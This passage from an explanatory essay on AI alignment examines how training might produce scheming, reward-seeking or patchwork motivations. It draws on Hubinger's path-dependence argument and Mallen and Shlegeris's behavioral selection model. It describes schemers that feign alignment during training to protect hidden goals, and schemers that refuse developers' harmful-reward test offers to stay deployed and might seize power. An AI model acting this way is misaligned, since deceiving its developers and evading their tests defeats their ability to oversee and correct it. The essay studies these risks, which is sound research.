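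A related argument is that training could simplify the goal of a system that is already scheming. If the system plays along for the sake of paperclips, and staples would be a simpler goal, training could slowly replace paperclips with staples, because both goals produce the same behaviour. It might be simpler still for the system to drop the hidden goal and want only reward. Carlsmith sees a tension here, because a system that expects training to erode its goal anyway has less reason to start scheming to protect it.

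### The order of learning

All of this assumes that training ends up in the same place whatever route it takes, which Hubinger calls low path dependence. His evidence includes networks that seem to make no progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm. There is also evidence against it: when researchers trained copies of the language model BERT on the same data, some of them handled new cases in completely different ways. If a 43-bit gap had separated those solutions and each bit halved the probability, the copies would almost never have disagreed. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously.

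If the route training takes matters, a goal's chances of emerging depend on whether each small change towards it earns more reward. In Hubinger's account, a network first learns rough substitutes for what its developers want, such as "go right" for "get the coin". Later it understands its training well enough to know what they want. Training can then replace the substitutes with a pointer to that knowledge, or turn them into long-term goals, which give the system a reason to do what training rewards. He thinks the second change is easier because it gives the full benefit at once, whereas a pointer has to be refined step by step.

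A commenter objected that a system can't pursue a long-term goal until it can plan that far ahead, and that a less capable system might acquire the pointer first. Pretraining strengthens this objection, because a model learns about requests and intentions first. If the path of training affects which goal a model ends up with, a goal about hydrogen is especially unlikely to develop, because caring slightly more about hydrogen brings no reward along the way.

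### Length as one pressure among several

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats length as one influence among several. Mallen and Shlegeris consider how far each motivation leads to behaviour that increases its own influence over the finished system. They combine this with "implicit priors", their term for everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely. The first factor corresponds roughly to the data in the formula above, and the second to length.

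Three kinds of motivation do best on the first part. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Schemers want influence as a means to a long-term goal. Kludges are patchworks of narrower motivations that together produce high-scoring behaviour. They can include conduct goals that apply only in certain situations, such as the norm on delivery dates.

The priors pull in different directions:

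- Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motivation can cover every situation with fewer parameters than a patchwork needs.
- Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers.
- Speed favours kludges, because a habit is quicker than working out what will score well.
- Prominence may favour the goals that developers intend, since they describe those goals to the model at length.

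A patchwork also lacks a suitable habit whenever the system meets a new kind of task, so training strengthens whatever general motivation already gets the task right. But if developers score behaviour in only a handful of ways, one narrow motivation for each might be enough. The variety of the warehouse system's training could therefore matter more than the length of any single goal.

Developers also select systems after training. They can offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful and see whether it accepts. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals its motivation, while a schemer that wants to stay in use may refuse. Such tests remove some bad motivations but can favour competent schemers. But developers may catch a schemer that mistakes a test for a real chance to seize power, and a schemer may sometimes give up influence to pursue its goal in another way.

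Mallen and Shlegeris don't put numbers on these pressures, so we can't use their model to work out whether 43 bits would outweigh the rest. They also say the model will help little if motivations depend heavily on the route training takes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that a system's own reflection might be the main cause of its motivations, and that systems may pass motivations to one another much as human cultures do. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that a system that starts out caring only about its scores could develop long-term aims while in use. So a warehouse system that left training with a short conduct goal might not keep it.
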